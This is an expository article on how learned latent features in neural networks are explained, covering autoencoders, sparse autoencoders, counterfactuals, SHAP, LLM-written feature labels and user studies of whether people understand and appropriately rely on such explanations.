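# How people understand and trust explanations of learned latent features

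## Latent features, explanations and what it means to understand or trust one

A neural network converts each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into lists of internal numbers called activations, which it uses to compute its output. Nobody decides in advance what these numbers represent, and their values are learned in training, so a person can't tell what they mean just by looking at them. A latent feature is one learned dimension or direction in these activations. People explain a latent feature by attaching something readable to it. This may be a short written description, or label, such as "stroke thickness", a few activating examples (inputs on which the feature is strongly active), or a counterfactual (an input changed to show what would alter the model's output). Engineers use such explanations for debugging, auditors want them for checking whether a model uses information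 it should not, and doctors want them for deciding whether to believe a model's reading of a scan. An explanation can be judged both on how well it describes the network and on how well it works for the person reading it.

### An image in five numbers

The easiest place to see latent features is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an input into a short code and to rebuild the input from that code. Take small grey images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels on a side, so that each image is a list of 784 brightness values. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns the 784 values into five numbers. Those five numbers are the code, and each of them is a latent feature. The second half, the decoder, turns the five numbers back into 784. During training a program compares every rebuilt image with its original and adjusts both halves to shrink the difference. Charte, Charte and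 colleagues (2020), in *An analysis on the use of autoencoders for representation learning*, give the usual measure of that difference, the mean squared error:

(1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the original, x′ᵢ is its brightness in the rebuilt image, and n is 784.

To find out what the third number of the code represents, one can encode an image, raise that number, leave the other four alone and look at what the decoder draws. If the strokes get thicker, "stroke thickness" is a reasonable label. But raising the number may also make the digit lean to the left and close a loop. Nothing in the training prevents this. As Charte and colleagues point out, the basic objective concerns only reconstruction, not the properties of the codes. The five numbers must together carry enough information to redraw the digit, but that information can be divided among them in many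 ways, and the objective does not favor the division into thickness, slant and width that a person would probably choose.

A short piece of algebra shows how little reconstruction settles. Write E for the encoder, D for the decoder, U for any rotation of the five-dimensional space of codes and Uᵀ for the rotation that undoes it. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, compare the original pair with a second one, which rotates the code on the way in and turns it back on the way out:

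E′(x) = U E(x) and D′(z) = D(Uᵀz)

D′(E′(x)) = D(UᵀU E(x)) = D(E(x))

Both pairs rebuild every image identically, pixel for pixel, so their errors are equal and give no reason to prefer one pair to the other. The features, however, have changed. Suppose two numbers in the first code were thickness, with the value 2, and slant, with the value 1. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with (2 − 1)/√2, about 0.71, and (2 + 1)/√2, about 2.12, each of which depends on both thickness and slant. Rolínek and colleagues give a similar example with faces, in which a code holds the direction of the head, the brightness of the skin and the length of the hair. After a rotation, the code's first number is 0.75 of the first feature plus 0.25 of the second plus 0.61 of the third. The rotated code rebuilds faces just as well, but nobody could name the feature that this number represents.

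Some training methods do favour particular axes. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder adds random noise to each number of the code separately. Rolínek and colleagues showed that this noise makes training favour some rotations of the code over others, which helps explain why such networks often produce nameable features. They think designers chose separate noise for computational convenience, which is why their title says "by accident". But a theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) shows that no method can always recover the separate factors behind the data from the inputs alone, without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. The theorem also covers codes whose distribution a rotation would visibly alter, so the problem is broader than the two lines of algebra suggest. *DSReg* (2026) tries to get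 around it by looking for an observable signal that does change when the features rotate.

### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

Most models that people want explained are not autoencoders, but their activations raise the same problem. The obvious unit to study is the individual neuron, as opposed to a direction that combines several neurons. Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and no short label fits such a neuron. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

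Superposition is the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons. A network has more features to represent than neurons, so it represents each feature as a direction across many neurons, and each neuron helps represent several features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) adds that neurons with a single meaning can occur in the same layer as polysemantic ones, perhaps because the network dedicates whole neurons to its most frequent or important features.

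If that account is right, one has to find the directions, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is an autoencoder whose inputs are another model's activations and whose code is longer than its input. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. An activation of 1,000 numbers might become a code of 16,000, of which all but 50 are zero. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model in this way. The objective in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) has two terms:

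‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ |zⱼ|

The first term is the error between the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. The second adds up the sizes of the numbers zⱼ in the code, and λ sets the weight of that sum. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. The penalty also shrinks the values of the features that remain active, so some later designs drop it and keep only the K largest numbers for each input, setting the rest to zero.

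Unlike the reconstruction error, the second term depends on the choice of axes. A single active feature of size 1 adds a penalty of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives two features of size 0.71, with a total penalty of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours some directions over others, though these may not be the directions a person would want. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, distinguish recovering a given structure from doing well on the objective. One concept can split across several features, or a specialised feature can activate in place of a broader one on some inputs, so that the broader feature stays at zero even though the information is present. Lamsiyah and colleagues regard a feature's description as a hypothesis about its behaviour that further inputs may refute.

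Researchers now disagree about whether SAEs are needed. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that superposition was the wrong diagnosis. A preliminary audit of one open language model suggested that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found one role, or one dominant role, for most neurons in another model, though some were genuinely polysemantic. Part of the disagreement may come from whether one looks at a neuron's inputs or its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, accept that a neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, but report that it contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.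 By contrast, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a larger number of neurons. A complete account of one prediction may therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it is clear. With or without SAEs, some people still have to write the labels and others have to use them.

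### Faithful, plausible, understood, trusted

Suppose the third number in the digit code tracks the total amount of ink. It is higher for thick strokes, but it is also higher for an 8 than for a 1. Someone looks at a few images, sees thick strokes wherever the number is high, and labels it "stroke thickness".

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model represents or does. The label is partly faithful, since it works for most pairs of 1s but fails for a thin 8 beside a thick 1. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that faithfulness should come in degrees because an explanation can only approximate the model. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. The label is very plausible because the idea is familiar and the images fit it.

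Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible kind here, because the judge would ignore an obviously bad one. They also object to treating people's ratings of an explanation as a measure of its faithfulness. Readers need the explanation because they don't know how the model works, so they can only report whether it sounds right. People can still help test an explanation by using it to make predictions, which a researcher then checks against the network.

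Any such check needs a definite claim to test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes this a general condition, on the grounds that faithfulness is a form of accuracy and only a definite claim can be accurate. Labels are often vague about what they claim. "Stroke thickness" might describe which images raise the feature's value or what the decoder does with that value, and the two can differ. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that pushes a language model towards the word "John" in two unrelated settings, when the prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. That description could be completely accurate about the neuron's inputs and still leave a reader with no idea of its effect.

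Comprehension is a reader's ability to use an explanation to predict or control the feature correctly. A researcher could test this by showing the thin 8 and the thick 1 and asking which has the higher third number. A reader who fully understands "stroke thickness" will choose the 1 and be wrong, because the label is wrong. Another reader may have a faithful label and misread it, and the score alone does not distinguish the two cases. The score also has to be compared with the chance level, which is what a person or program would score without understanding the feature. A score of 55% is poor with two images to choose from, where chance is 50%, but very good with ten, where chance is 10%.

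*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies and separated objective understanding, which researchers measure with tasks, from subjective understanding, the feeling that one understands, which they measure with ratings. Explanations raised the ratings more consistently than the task scores.

Trust is a reader's stated or felt confidence in a model or an explanation. Three well-chosen images may be enough to produce it before the reader has made any predictions.

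### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude that a questionnaire can measure, while reliance is what a reader does with a model's output. Studies have often used one word for both. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments that set out to measure trust. One counted how often people followed a model's judgment on whether a hotel review was genuine, and the other surveyed people about an algorithm for university admissions. The two results are hard to compare because people who are busy or unsure of themselves may follow a system they distrust, and people may also ignore a system they rate highly. Scharowski and colleagues expect trust to make reliance more likely without determining it.

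Reliance is appropriate when the reader accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones, so more reliance is not better in itself. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call accepting wrong outputs over-reliance and rejecting correct ones under-reliance. They conclude from 22 studies that trust ratings do not show which of these is happening.

In an invented example, a model decides whether each of 100 handwritten digits is a 1 or a 7, and it is right 70 times. A reader first goes through all 100 with only the model's answers, then goes through a comparable set that also includes a label and some activating examples for the feature behind each answer. The reader's average trust rating rises from 4.2 to 5.6 on a seven-point scale. The names in the cells come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026).

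| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (70 cases) | Correct adherence: 56 without explanations, 63 with | Detrimental override (under-reliance): 14 without, 7 with |
| Model wrong (30 cases) | Detrimental adherence (over-reliance): 10 without, 24 with | Corrective override: 20 without, 6 with |

Without explanations, the reader gets 56 + 20 = 76 digits right, which is better than the model's 70. With them, the reader gets 63 + 6 = 69 right, slightly worse than accepting every output. A study that measured only trust would show an improvement, as would one that counted acceptances, which rise from 66 to 87. The reader also accepts more of the correct outputs, 90% instead of 80%. But acceptance of wrong outputs, in the bottom row, rises from 33% to 80%, so the reader now treats right and wrong outputs almost alike. Real readers can behave similarly. Mishra and colleagues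 found that extra detail about a model's advice made people follow it more without helping them tell good advice from bad.

The table doesn't show what the reader would have answered alone. Someone who accepts a correct output may have relied on it or already agreed with it. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis had people answer before seeing the model's answer, then recorded whether they changed theirs.

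The chain from the network to the decision thus has five links: a feature, an explanation of it, the reader's understanding, the reader's confidence and the reader's decision. Good decisions do not show that the earlier links are sound. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words on which a model based its answer. Instead, it highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. All of these explanations are false, but readers find the nouns and verbs more convincing, accept those answers more often, and make better decisions than they would have made without help.

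## How a latent feature is turned into something a person can read

Someone could label the third number in the digit code "stroke thickness" after raising it and looking at what the decoder draws, or after looking for what images with a high value have in common. The first method tests a cause, because it changes something inside the network and observes the effect. The second finds only a correlation, so the number may track something other than the shared property, as when the images shared thick strokes but the number tracked the amount of ink. Most methods for explaining latent features use one of these approaches, and they differ in what they leave out.

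### Changing one number and decoding the result

In a traversal, a researcher moves one number in steps from a chosen starting code, and the reader sees the decoded results in a row. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, apply this to a variational autoencoder that generates traffic scenarios for testing driver-assistance systems. Their model compresses a highway manoeuvre into ten numbers, and the traversal of number k is

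z(α) = z₀ + α · σₖ · eₖ, with α running from −3 to 3

Here z₀ is the average code in the training data, σₖ is the standard deviation of the code's kth number, and eₖ is a list with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere, so an α of 2 means two standard deviations above average. The decoder turns each code into a trajectory, and a program measures physical quantities such as the final speed. The researchers then correlate these quantities with α. They also check the shape of the response, because doubling a change in the code does not always double the change in the manoeuvre.

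The choice of starting code matters when changing one latent number to see what it does. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) uses an autoencoder that compresses galaxy images into 32 numbers. It sets one number to 1 or 10 and the other 31 to zero, then shows the image the decoder produces. Some of these images show elongated sources at various angles, and others show rounder ones. Few real galaxies are likely to have such a code, so the book also changes single numbers in the code of a real galaxy.

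A traversal can completely hide interactions between numbers in the code. Suppose a decoder sets a digit's slant to the product of the first and second numbers, both of which average zero. Starting from the average code, a traversal of either number leaves the slant at zero. A reader who sees both rows will conclude that neither number affects slant, even though setting both to 2 gives a slant of 4.

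Sliders let the reader look for such effects. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, gave people one slider per number and an image that changed as they moved it. They cite cognitive load theory, which holds that interacting parts are harder to understand when explained separately. One slider per number works with five numbers, but the codes of StyleGAN2, an image generator, can have 512 or more, and *LatentGandr* (2026) describes a slider for each as a naive approach. It instead finds the main directions in which codes vary near a given point and offers those as controls, but a control may do something different in another part of the space.

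### Finding or making inputs that activate the feature

Many networks have no decoder to turn an altered activation into a picture. An image classifier, for instance, outputs only a list of class scores. Features in these networks are usually explained with a page of activating examples. A program runs a large collection of images through the network and displays the ones with the highest values for the feature.

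Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, looked for readable dimensions in VGG-16, an image classifier. They used its activations to choose the odd one out in 20 million sets of three images, drawn from 24,102 photographs of objects, and fitted 70 dimensions that predict the choices. Twelve people then labelled each dimension after looking at the images that scored highest on it. Some dimensions seemed to concern categories such as food, and others visual properties such as "round" or "green".

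A photo of a green apple on a wooden table could be among the top images because of the apple's colour, its shape or the table. To narrow this down, Mahner and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate how much each region of an image contributes to a value and shows the result as a heatmap. If the heatmap highlights the apple, the table is probably irrelevant. The heatmap still doesn't separate "green" from "round", because both properties occupy the same pixels.

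Researchers can also generate an image instead of finding one. Mahner and colleagues adjusted the latent code of an image generator, StyleGAN XL, step by step to raise the predicted value of a dimension. If the resulting images are all green but vary in shape, colour is a better label than shape. However, the generator can only produce the kinds of images it has learned, so an unusual trigger may never appear. The predicted value also comes from a linear regression that explained at least 75% of each dimension's variance, so it is only approximate.

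In this study, the heatmaps and generated images mostly agreed with the labels people had given. But Mahner and colleagues call the interpretability only "seemingly consistent", because they found substantial differences when they compared the dimensions directly with ones derived from 4.7 million human judgments. This is a general weakness of top examples. If 10,000 images activate a feature and the reader sees the ten strongest, the reader sees only the most extreme 0.1% of cases.

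### Changing an input until the model changes its answer

A doctor may want to know why a model reports an enlarged heart without being interested in any single latent feature. A counterfactual explains the model's output by changing the image's latent code. Changing the pixels directly works badly because tiny adjustments, chosen to raise the model's output, can change its answer while the image looks the same to a person.

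Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, avoid this by changing the code of an autoencoder trained on chest X-rays. With E and D again for the encoder and decoder, and f for a separately trained classifier, an image x has the code z = E(x), and Latent Shift computes

z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z and then x_λ = D(z_λ)

Each entry in the gradient ∂f(D(z))/∂z is the rate at which the classifier's output changes as the corresponding number in the code rises. In an invented example, the code is (0.5, 1.0) and the gradient is (0.2, −0.1). Adding λ times the gradient to the code, with λ = 10, gives (2.5, 0.0), and the decoded image should show more of what the classifier responds to. With λ = −10, the code becomes (−1.5, 2.0), and the image should show less of it. Cohen and colleagues search for values of λ that lower the prediction by 30% and raise it by 5%, then join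 the images into a short looping animation. They found diseases easiest to see when the animation removed them.

The reader can see only what the autoencoder can reconstruct. With a very large code, the changes in the image were spotty and did not clearly alter how the disease looked. With a smaller code, the heart seemed to change size, but if the code was too small, details such as the ribs disappeared. Cohen and colleagues chose a code of 4,608 numbers, partly by looking at the results, although larger codes had scored better on overlap with the regions that experts had marked.

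The autoencoder also changes the image before any shift takes place. Encoding and decoding alone lowered the predictions by 0.12 on average when the disease was present and by 0.04 when it was not. For enlarged hearts, one classifier's average prediction on positive images fell from 0.53 to 0.40, below the 0.5 threshold for a positive result. The animation a radiologist watches may therefore start from an image that the model would no longer classify as positive.

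Zeng, Guo and Kristoffersen (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe latent-space counterfactuals as efficient but often less faithful than those that edit the image itself. Their method works out which regions need to change and copies the rest from the original. It also deals with cases where the step that makes an image more natural opposes the step that changes the classifier's answer. *LeapFactual* (2025) adds that gradients can vanish inside the generator or the classifier, and that with many classes the path to the desired class may pass through others.

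Invertible neural networks remove the reconstruction problem. Every image has exactly one code in such a network, and running the network backwards recovers the image exactly. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, trained one to distinguish two kinds of invented animal built from blocks. The network φ turns an image into a code z = φ(x), and a linear classifier computes the score f(x) = wᵀz + b, whose sign decides the class. The counterfactual and the resulting change in the score are

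x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw) and Δf = wᵀ(z + αw) − wᵀz = α wᵀw

For example, let w = (1, 2), z = (1, −1) and b = 0. The score is 1 − 2 = −1. Since wᵀw = 5, a step of α = 0.4 raises the score by 0.4 × 5 = 2. The new code is (1.4, −0.2), and its score is 1.4 − 0.4 = 1, so the animal's predicted class changes. This step can be calculated without a search, and its effect on the score doesn't depend on the decoder.

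Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *ECINN*, use a different direction, from the average code of the predicted class to the average code of the target class. They expect averaging to cancel out anything unrelated to the class, such as the background. Their method needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas some competing methods evaluate the classifier a thousand times or more. It produces one image on the boundary between the two classes and another that the model classifies as the target with high confidence.

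Even with exact inversion, a reader can't tell which visible change mattered. The classifier that Sixt and colleagues trained relied mostly on the position of the animal's legs and somewhat on its colour. A step along w can alter both, and the formula gives the total change in the score without showing how much each contributed. Hvilshøj and colleagues also warn that their images are not counterfactuals in the stricter causal sense. An image of a face with makeup shows what changes the model's prediction, not what would happen if the person put makeup on.

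### Comparing a feature with attributes that already have names

When a dataset has named attributes, a researcher can test which of them a feature varies with. The usual measure is R², the share of the variance in one quantity that a fitted function of another explains. When the fit is a straight line and involves a single attribute, R² is the square of the correlation between the feature and that attribute.

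Suppose a bank trains an autoencoder on card transactions and finds a feature with a correlation of 0.8 with the purchase amount. Since 0.8² = 0.64, the amount accounts for 64% of the feature's variance, and the bank labels it "large purchases". If every quantity is measured in standard deviations from its average, the feature is

z = 0.8a + 0.6u

where a is the amount and u is whatever else the feature contains, uncorrelated with a. The two parts contribute 0.64 and 0.36 to the variance. Let u be the distance between the shop and the customer's home, which nobody at the bank compared with the feature.

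A television bought from a local shop, with a = 2 and u = 0, gives the feature a value of 1.6, and so does an average-sized purchase made far from home, with a = 0 and u = 2.67. A reviewer who sees 1.6 next to the label "large purchases" will wrongly think the second purchase was expensive.

None of the missing 36% is noise in this case, though the reviewer may also dismiss it as such. It is larger than it sounds, because a variance of 0.36 is a standard deviation of 0.6. Someone who predicts the feature from the amount will typically be off by 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1 for someone who knows nothing about the purchase. An auditor checking whether the bank treats people differently for shopping far from home would overlook this feature because of its label.

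The share of variance a label explains also doesn't measure how the rest of the model uses the feature. Suppose another feature already carries the amount, and the bank's fraud detector computes its score as z − 0.8a. That equals 0.6u, so the score depends only on distance, and the label describes none of the feature's effect on the decision even though it explains 64% of the feature's variance.

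Even the 64% may be due to another attribute that correlates with the amount. Tognaccini, Saetta and Iaccarino (2026), in *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders to compress simulated airflow around wing sections into two numbers, then used both numbers to predict known physical quantities. They varied only the wing's thickness and its angle to the air. Across four training runs, R² was between 0.88 and 0.94 for the angle and between 0.86 and 0.90 for drag, above their threshold of 0.85. For thickness it was only 0.13 to 0.29. Someone who tested only drag would have concluded that the two numbers encode drag, but Tognaccini and colleagues note that the numbers' relation to drag may come partly from the angle.

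A linear fit can miss information that a latent code contains. In the traffic model of Mammen and colleagues, a linear fit recovered the starting and final speeds with an R² of at least 0.94, but it reached at most 0.11 for the durations of a manoeuvre's phases. A small neural network reached 0.46 to 0.66 for those durations from the same codes. A researcher who tried only linear fits would have reported that the model barely represents duration. A fit can also find information in the code that the decoder ignores, so Mammen and colleagues run traversals too.

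With many features and many attributes, the comparison becomes a table. Shafi, Chatterjee and Eliassi-Rad (2024), in *Generating Human Understandable Explanations for Node Embeddings*, build one for networks of connected nodes, such as the members of a club and their friendships. An embedding algorithm gives each node a list of latent numbers y, and the researchers compute a list of readable attributes f, including the number of connections and how far the node's neighbours are connected to each other. The entry for latent dimension i and attribute j is

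Eᵢⱼ = yᵢ fⱼ / (‖y‖ ‖f‖)

The reader sees a grid with dimensions as rows and attributes as columns, where darker cells mean higher values. For a node with latent numbers (0.9, 0.1) and attributes (0.8, 0.2), the products before division are 0.72 and 0.18 in the first row and 0.08 and 0.02 in the second. The cell linking the first dimension to the first attribute is darkest because both values are high for this node. That alone doesn't show that the dimension and the attribute rise and fall together across the network.

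The choice of columns also limits what anyone can find. Shafi and colleagues demonstrate this with an embedding of two tightly connected groups joined by a bridge. If the columns describe a node's role, ordinary members of the two groups have nearly identical tables. If the columns instead give distances to chosen nodes, the tables distinguish the two groups, even though the embedding is the same.

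### Crediting the columns of a table

Data about patients and customers often come in columns that already mean something, so a reader may only want to know which columns produced a result. SHAP, a widely used method, divides a model's output among its inputs. It uses Shapley values from game theory, which divide a team's winnings according to how much each player adds, averaged over the possible smaller teams. SHAP treats each column as a player. It replaces some columns with values from a background set of other records, runs the model, and averages how much each column changes the output. Kernel SHAP estimates these averages from a sample of column combinations, without access to the model's internals.

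*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) applies SHAP to autoencoders used to find unusual records. These autoencoders rebuild ordinary records well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error raises an alert. The method ranks the columns by error and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for a chosen share of the total error, such as 80%. For each of these columns, it treats the rebuilt value as the model's output and uses Kernel SHAP to calculate how much each of the other columns contributed to it. It then separates the columns that pushed the rebuilt value away from the true value, and so contributed to the anomaly, from those that pulled it closer.

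One example is a large prescription of painkillers for a healthy 30-year-old man who was recently in a car accident. The true amount is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the autoencoder rebuilds it as 0.01. His age, his lack of illness and a previous prescription five days earlier pushed the value down and are shown in red. The accident pushed it up and is shown in blue. An investigator can see why the record looked odd and what might justify it, whereas a list of errors would show only that the amount was hard to rebuild.

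The method's results depend on the background set. Antwarg and colleagues built artificial records in which one column was the sum of two others, corrupted 5,000 of them and checked whether the method identified the right columns. It missed a column in seven cases, but got all seven right when they enlarged the background set. A more basic limitation is that the method treats the autoencoder as a black box, so it explains a reconstructed value but not what the latent features represent.

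To measure how much each column contributes to a latent coordinate, one needs a function that computes the coordinate from the columns. Some popular methods don't provide one, such as t-SNE, which arranges records on a two-dimensional map but gives no formula for placing a new record. Jung, He and colleagues (2026), in *MEDALLION*, therefore train a neural encoder to reproduce the map by minimising the average squared distance between the encoder's outputs and the original positions. They then explain the encoder with methods such as integrated gradients, which multiplies a column's difference from a baseline by the coordinate's average slope with respect to that column between the baseline and the record.

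On a map of immune cells described by 6,912 genes, the highest-scoring genes for B cells included CD79B and MS4A1, which biologists already use to identify these cells. On a map of mouse brain cells, the top ten genes for astrocytes contained no consistent markers, and these cells were also among the badly reconstructed ones. The encoder is a stand-in for t-SNE, so it could match every position on the map and still use the genes differently, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. They also advise against drawing causal conclusions from the scores.

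*FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear approximation to the map around each record, using the record's neighbours, instead of relying on a stand-in network. It then derives one score per column rather than one for each axis. The same calculation shows how much the map stretches or squeezes that neighbourhood, which is useful to know before interpreting the distance between two points. The method assumes that the map is smooth around the record.

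### Having a language model write the label

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, far too many for people to examine. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, use a second language model to describe them. They run 10 million tokens (words or word fragments) through the model under study and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they select 40 activating examples of 32 tokens, highlight the activating tokens and state how strongly each one activates the feature. They then give these examples to the second model and ask for a short description, such as one that begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". They put the cost at $200 per million features.

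People who use a label usually see only the finished phrase, but its wording depends on which examples were chosen. When Paulo and colleagues showed only the strongest activations, the labels were concise and specific but failed to describe weaker ones. Labels based on a random sample from a broader range covered more activations, but sometimes described the strongest ones less well. Examples drawn evenly from every level of activation could produce labels too broad to be informative. Some features have few or no examples to choose from. In one large sparse autoencoder, about 15% of features never became active on the 10 million tokens. A method that shows 32 tokens at a time will also miss features that depend on a long passage.

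Activating examples can also miss a feature's effect on the model's output, as with the neuron that promotes "John". Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, write labels from outputs as well as inputs. One of their methods multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next words, then lists the words with the highest and lowest results. This takes little compute, but they class it as correlational. Another method tests the feature's causal effect by fixing it at a high value while the model processes 32 random passages and recording which words' scores rise or fall most.

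Labels based on activating examples generally described a feature's inputs better, while labels based on outputs described its effects better. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall. For example, one feature was active on sentences about business and competition, and amplifying it promoted the idea of war. Neither observation gives a good label alone, but together they suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

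Another remedy is to test a label and revise it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes a label, writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and measures the feature's activation on each. It then revises the label where its predictions failed. The first label for one feature described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology. The revised labels all added that the text was informal French, which turned out to be the main trigger. When several different labels do equally well, the system reports the feature as polysemantic instead of picking one.

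With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writer, a revised label ranked first for 79% of 300 features. But up to four revisions competed with one original, and with five equally good labels, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The French feature is better evidence, because the controls exposed a specific mistake that the activating examples alone had not prevented.

In the table below, a method tests a cause if it changes something in the network or its input and observes the effect on the model. None of the methods tests causes in the world outside the model.

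| Method | What the reader sees | What it hides | Cause or correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traversal or slider | Decoded results as one number changes | Interactions, especially in a traversal; behaviour far from the starting code | Cause: the number's effect on the decoder |
| Activating examples with heatmaps | The strongest inputs and the regions that matter in them | Weaker activations; effects on the output | Correlation; the heatmap adds an estimate of sensitivity |
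| Synthetic maximising image | An exaggerated input | Triggers that the image generator cannot draw | Cause: the image's effect on the feature's estimated value |
| Latent Shift | An animation in which the prediction rises or falls | Details the autoencoder loses or alters | Cause: the decoded change's effect on the classifier |
| Invertible-network counterfactual | An image with a known change in score | Which of several visible changes mattered | Cause: the whole change's effect on the classifier |
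| Attribute regression or table | How closely a feature matches each named attribute | Unlisted attributes; the content of the unexplained share | Correlation |
| SHAP on reconstruction error | Columns that pushed a rebuilt value away from the truth or towards it | The latent features; the influence of the background set | Cause: the columns' effect on the rebuilt value |
| Attribution through a distilled encoder | A score per column for each coordinate | Differences between the encoder and the original method | Sensitivity of the stand-in; only correlation for the original |
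| Label from activating examples | A short phrase | Weaker activations; effects on the output | Correlation |
| Label from amplifying the feature | A short phrase about the words it promotes | What activates the feature | Cause: the feature's effect on the output |

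## Testing understanding by having people control the features

Someone who understands the five numbers in the digit code should be able to set them to produce a particular digit. Ross and colleagues built a test on this idea and called it interactive reconstruction. A person sees two decoded images and moves sliders, one per number, until the first image matches the second. Ross and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had measured people's understanding of learned dimensions by having people control them.

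### Matching a target

For each question, a program picks two codes, z and z′, usually those of real examples kept out of training. With g for the decoder, the person sees x = g(z) and x′ = g(z′), along with a readout of how closely they agree. Moving the sliders changes z, and the question ends when

d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here d is a measure of distance between the two images and ε is a threshold. For handwritten digits, Ross and colleagues turned every pixel black or white and used

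d(x, x′) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of white pixels in the two images, and ε is 0.25. Suppose the images have 100 and 90 white pixels and share 80. Together they cover 110, so they overlap by 80/110, or 73%, just short of the 75% required. Only the images have to match, so any slider settings that produce a close enough picture will do.

The program logs every slider movement. Ross and colleagues use the log to calculate the share of questions a person completes, the time taken, and the total distance the sliders travel. They also add up the error over the whole attempt, which gives a lower total for someone who gets close quickly. People also rate the difficulty from 1 to 7. They can skip a question after 30 seconds of active trying, or 45 seconds for handwritten digits.

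To find out whether the test measures understanding, Ross and colleagues needed some models that people should clearly find easier to understand than others. They therefore used two artificial datasets with known factors. The images in dSprites show a small figure that varies in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Each example in Sinelines is a curve:

xₜ = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

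The five factors are slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase. For each dataset, they compared a ground-truth model, whose sliders control exactly these factors, with a variational autoencoder and a plain autoencoder, each with five learned dimensions.

Of the 90 crowd workers, 60 did a simpler guessing task, so the completion rates for each dataset come from 15 people, who tried five questions with each model. On dSprites they completed 75% of the questions with the ground-truth model, 51% with the variational autoencoder and 15% with the plain autoencoder. On Sinelines the rates were 83%, 63% and 34%. After a strict correction for 435 statistical tests, the gap between the ground-truth model and the plain autoencoder remained significant on both datasets, but the variational autoencoder's differences from the other two did not.

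Three graduate students also worked on these datasets while thinking aloud. One of them named all five controls of the dSprites ground-truth model during the first question, but could not work out what the plain autoencoder's sliders did. Even with the ground-truth model, the crowd workers failed a quarter of the dSprites questions. People can fail a question because they could not reach 90% agreement between the images, the threshold on these datasets, even if the sliders made sense to them.

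### Handwritten digits

The true factors behind handwritten digits are unknown, so here Ross and colleagues compared methods that researchers expected to differ. Another 105 crowd workers tried seven questions each, with 15 people per model. With five learned dimensions, the average completion rate was 0.38 for the plain autoencoder and 0.40 for the variational autoencoder. It was 0.51 for InfoGAN, an image generator trained so that some of its inputs tend to have visible effects, and 0.62 for a β-TCVAE, a variational autoencoder with an added penalty for statistical dependence between dimensions. A semi-supervised version of the β-TCVAE, which is given each digit's identity during training, reached 0.73.

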